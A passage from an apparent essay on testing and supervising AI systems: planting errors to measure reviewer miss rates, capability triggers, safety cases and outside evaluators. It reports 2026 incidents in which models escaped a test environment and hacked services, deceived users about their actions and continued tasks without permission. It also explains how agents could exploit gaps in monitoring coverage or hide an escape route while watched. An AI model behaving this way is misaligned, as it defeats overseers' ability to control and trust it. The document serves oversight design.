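It is less convincing where only the system can follow the reasoning. A patient who doesn't understand an anaesthetist's work relies on other anaesthetists who do, and who can testify if something goes wrong. When no person can follow an AI's reasoning, there are no such experts to rely on. Other AI systems might take their place, but they may share its faults. Raz's principle doesn't solve this problem for the dementia drugs either, because there will be no record to judge for decades.

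Rost's argument is limited to a single system that greatly exceeds its overseers in almost every relevant area, and Rost accepts that several systems checking one another could change some of the conclusions. Rost also assumes that a system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. The Erdős disproof and the chess experiment suggest that this is only partly true, since people could understand some superhuman results after a system had found them.

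The philosopher David Estlund warns against confusing an expert with a boss, because knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to decide. This applies even to AI that is not superintelligent. Suppose a benefits office has an AI that detects fraud correctly 95% of the time, but nobody can follow its reasoning. A claimant whose payments stop can't challenge that reasoning, and may be one of the AI's mistakes. The office could instead use the AI to choose which files a caseworker investigates, and stop a payment only when the caseworker finds evidence that the claimant can see and dispute.

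## Testing whether supervision still works and deciding when to change it

Supervision can stop working without any visible failure. The reviewers in the benefits office still sign off letters and complaints are still rare, but nobody knows how many mistakes are getting through. An organisation can find out by testing its own checks:

1. List the tasks the AI does, and split any that could have different outcomes. "Writing decision letters", for example, includes calculating a payment and explaining it.
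2. For each task, write down which errors each check should catch.
3. Give the check some errors of that kind and count how many it misses.
4. Before seeing the count, decide what result will force a change, and what the change will be.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model, the software around it or the type of work changes.

Writing down the errors often reveals a gap before any testing starts. For example, the office may find that two of its checks cover wrong amounts and none covers letters sent to the wrong person. It also matters to decide in advance which result would prompt a change, because a manager who has already seen a bad result can usually think of a reason to ignore it.

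### Planting errors

Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The benefits office could similarly slip 30 letters with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work. As with a drug trial that finds no injuries, the highest miss rate p that fits a perfect result at 95% confidence follows from

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

Finding 30 out of 30 therefore supports only a claim that reviewers miss fewer than about 10% of these errors. To support a claim of under 1%, the office needs

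n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 planted errors with none missed. A single miss raises the requirement to 473.

| Planted errors | Missed | Highest miss rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

Reviewing 299 letters at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. The result is also an average miss rate across all the planted errors. If the office divides the errors equally among five kinds, it has about 60 of each, and a perfect score is evidence that reviewers miss under 5% of any one kind.

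The office may not need such a strict standard. Its reviewers have to catch 85% of errors to keep faulty letters down to six a month, and missing one of 30 planted errors is just enough to support that they do. But good reviewers who miss only 5% of errors would still miss two or more in about 45% of 30-error tests, so the office would often change an arrangement that was working. With 100 planted errors and up to eight misses allowed, the test is about as strict, and the same reviewers would fail it only 6% of the time.

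For the result to mean anything, the test has to count correct letters that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted error. The errors should resemble the AI's own mistakes, which are usually more plausible than typos. They should also be rare, since reviewers who expect them will read more carefully. Thirty planted errors in a month's 20,000 letters would raise the error rate only from 0.2% to 0.35%. The office must also keep a list of the planted letters and withdraw every one before it reaches a claimant.

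Real errors can provide a second estimate. Suppose two reviewers read the same letters separately. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that both found. If they work independently, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

They found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. If both tend to notice the same easy errors, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low.

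### Errors nobody can think of

Both methods fail when people cannot check the AI's work. People can plant only errors they can think of. A doctor could put a wrong dose or an invented study into the argument for the dementia drugs, and a reviewer might find every planted error, but we would still not know whether there was a mistake in the part of the argument that no person can follow. Two reviewers also cannot estimate the number of errors that neither could recognise.

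Another AI could plant subtler errors, but someone would still have to know that the original was sound and that the change made it wrong. Ebadian and colleagues made pairs from published experiment designs, and some of the pairs were invalid even though people can read those designs.

It is easier to test whether an AI can do something forbidden than whether its reasoning is right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet from inside its training systems, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. Engineers can see whether a message got out even if they don't understand how the model sent it. But a model might pass this test by finding a way out and not using it while people are watching.

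Real attackers may also try harder than testers. To compensate, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

Such tests support a conclusion about the next model only if it isn't too different from the one tested. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on approximate continuity, the assumption that AI's general abilities won't make large jumps when computing power and research effort increase gradually. This assumption still allows for fast progress. If progress speeds up, an organisation that tests every January could find that its AI has changed several times since the last test.

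### Signs that a task is changing outcome

Between tests, an overseer can watch for signs that AI is reaching human level on a task, or moving from human level to beyond what humans can check. Each sign also has other possible explanations, so the overseer should test further before changing the supervision.

| Sign | Possible change in the AI | Other explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
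| Experts no longer agree on which of two outputs is better | Both are as good as the experts can judge | These experts never agreed much | Have them compare human work of known quality |
| Checking takes longer than doing the task | The work is harder to follow | The work is only longer or badly documented | Time them on human work of the same length |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | It makes few mistakes | Reviewers have stopped reading | Plant errors |
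| Test scores are close to the maximum | It has mastered the tested work | The questions were in its training data | Write new questions of the same kind |

The signs are more informative together than separately. If reviewers approve 99% of letters and still catch planted errors, the AI probably writes letters as well as people do. If they catch the planted errors but can't agree about anything else, part of the work may now be beyond what they can check.

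Checking time is simple to record. If a housing officer can write a reply in 12 minutes and check the AI's in three, the ratio of checking time to writing time is 0.25. As the ratio approaches 1, checking a reply takes almost as long as writing one, and a busy office will be tempted to stop checking.

Tasks can also move back. If benefit rules change, an AI that had matched the caseworkers might fall well behind them for a few months, and an office that had stopped reviewing the AI's letters would have to resume.

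Saturated tests are the most common of these signs. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and they recommend tests that add new questions every month or keep some permanently secret. Early in 2026, their own indicators included FrontierMath as a test on which AI remained well below experts, but by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly saturated even its hardest tier.

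### Triggers and thresholds

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

Both triggers are open to interpretation. The AI translation of Bun would surely have taken people far longer than two weeks, so it arguably already meets the software trigger, though translation may be an unusually easy case. The research trigger depends on what counts as a unit of research. An AI that writes 90% of a laboratory's code but chooses none of its experiments could be above or below 50%.

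The RAND report warns against letting such indicators trigger an automatic response. AI has passed professional examinations and reached the limit of what difficult tests can measure without any dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues therefore see indicators mainly as a way to organise regular assessment.

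This caution makes sense for a national government, whose best response depends on circumstances it can't foresee. It is less convincing for the benefits office, which has one task, a known volume of letters and a measurable miss rate. The office can commit to reading more letters, or sending fewer, if its reviewers miss nine of 100 planted errors.

AI developers have committed to similar thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. The policies also call for tests during training, before release and afterwards. Shah and colleagues propose tying each dangerous ability to a test score and forecasting when a model will reach that score, to decide how soon the safeguards must be ready.

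OpenAI's first safety framework, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, required new tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that means a test about every 3.6 months. The rule's advantage is that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. An office that buys its AI can't see how much compute went into it, so it should retest whenever the supplier changes the version or turns on a feature such as memory.

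Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of its pace, so one lucky month wouldn't count. At double the pace, an annual review would cover what used to be two years of change. It is hard to know how fast research would have gone without AI, because engineers' estimates vary widely.

A newer proposal ties thresholds to supervision. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. On 22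 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on how to measure progress and how monitoring must improve before each threshold.

One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the right piece a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, and lower is better. Developers could calculate perplexity with little computation and use it to compare models tested on the same text. Because it measures a model's ability, it could show when better monitoring is due, but developers would still need separate tests to find out whether the monitoring works.

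### What the 2026 incidents revealed

An automatic score usually records whether an AI agent finished its task. It leaves out harmful actions along the way unless somebody thought to check for them. Several incidents in 2026 showed how much these scores can leave out.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured during limited use by staff. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

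The same month, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on staff use of its leading models and on its most advanced training runs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover every training or testing job in which a model could use tools. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

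Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found ways agents could have avoided monitoring.

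Any test of a monitor has to account for coverage, the share of activity the monitor examines. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions it examines. At 75% coverage it catches about 74% of all harmful actions, and at 94% coverage about 93%. If testers plant errors only in the monitored activity, they will measure a catch rate of 99% in both cases. An agent that can tell which activity is unmonitored could make the true rate much lower by taking its harmful actions there.

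An overseer should read some complete records of what the AI did, chosen at random, without a list of expected faults. Sampling won't reliably find rare problems, but the overseer can turn each unexpected fault into a planted error for the next test, much as OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and Fortune reported in August that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. In September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it resumed on 1 October, after blocking internet access and using AI agents to test the new barriers. The testing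 agents found further flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that its earlier checks missed a lot.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also continued tasks without asking users for permission. In this case, tests before release worked as intended, and OpenAI acted on a bad result.

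UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators had not verified this. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. However, outside evaluations are more useful to the public if evaluators can publish their findings and return to test the fixes.

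### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, organised into claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

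IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes a process in which several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time, training would pause automatically. Managers' performance reviews would cover the safety case and their response to incidents. The automatic pause is a useful protection against inattention, since the run can't continue if a tired or absent employee misses the alert. The vetoes are a weaker protection because the managers who hold them work for a company that loses money when training stops.

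Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for the deliberate misuse of AI. One is an argument that the system is unable to cause the harm. The other is an argument, based on the results of attacks by testers, that the safeguards are strong enough even if the system could cause the harm. An inability argument holds only until a new model does the dangerous task well.

The benefits office could write a safety case on one page. It would claim that no more than six faulty letters go out each month, and the evidence would be

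20,000 letters × 0.2% with errors × 15% missed = 6

Setting this out makes the weakest figure easier to find. If the 0.2% comes from two errors in a sample of 1,000 letters, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, and the office might be sending out 19 faulty letters a month. The page should also state when the claim no longer applies, for example if the office sends more letters or the supplier changes the model.

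### Which measures suit which outcome

The table shows which measures are worthwhile under all three outcomes and which under only some of them.

| Measure | Shortfall | Parity | Beyond human checking | Cost of preparing for the wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the error rates of staff and AI for each task | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off where people can see results | Some staff time |
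| Limit what the AI can do alone, and keep a working way to stop it | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off most | Slower work |
| Plant errors in reviewers' work | Pays off | Pays off | Covers only errors people can conceive | About 50 hours for 299 letters |
| Have a person read every output | Pays off | Too slow, and attention fades | Gives false reassurance | Wages, with many errors still missed |
| Read a random sample and all serious cases | Misses errors that a full review would catch | Pays off | Catches only errors people can recognise | Avoidable errors if the AI is still weak |
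| Stop training human experts | Removes the people who catch errors | Saves money, but leaves nobody to take over | Leaves nobody to learn from the AI | Years to rebuild the skills |
| Wait for a formal proof or long trial before acting | Rarely worth the delay | Worthwhile for a few serious cases | Pays off | Good advice arrives months or years late |

Error records, limits on the AI's powers and planted errors are the safest measures to adopt. The last row shows the most harmful mistake that comes from supervising too strictly. For example, a hospital that demanded a ten-year trial for every AI suggestion a doctor could check in a minute would harm patients without making anyone safer.

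There is a serious case against preparing early. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present problems, and that hasty restrictions could block defensive uses of AI. These losses are spread thinly and appear late, so people give them less weight than a disaster they can picture. Caution also burdens developers; OpenAI said its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safeguards designed today may also suit only a kind of AI that nobody builds.

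Shah and colleagues accept that people must prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear, a problem they call the evidence dilemma. They still leave the most speculative risks for later and prefer measures that developers can add quickly to existing systems. Developers can reasonably wait to add such measures, as long as somebody tests often enough to notice when they become necessary.

The benefits office can estimate how many extra faulty letters it would send if it waited to act. Suppose it plants errors every three months and would need another two months to reorganise its reviews. If reviewers started to catch only 40% of errors instead of 85%, the office would send out 24 faulty letters a month instead of six. In the worst case, this would last five months and produce 90 extra faulty letters. Reorganising in advance would prevent only the 36 from the last two months, and would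 prevent none if the decline never came. But if the remedy were to recruit and train new caseworkers, which might take two years, that delay alone would produce about 430 extra faulty letters. The office would then have a much stronger reason to start before the test fails.
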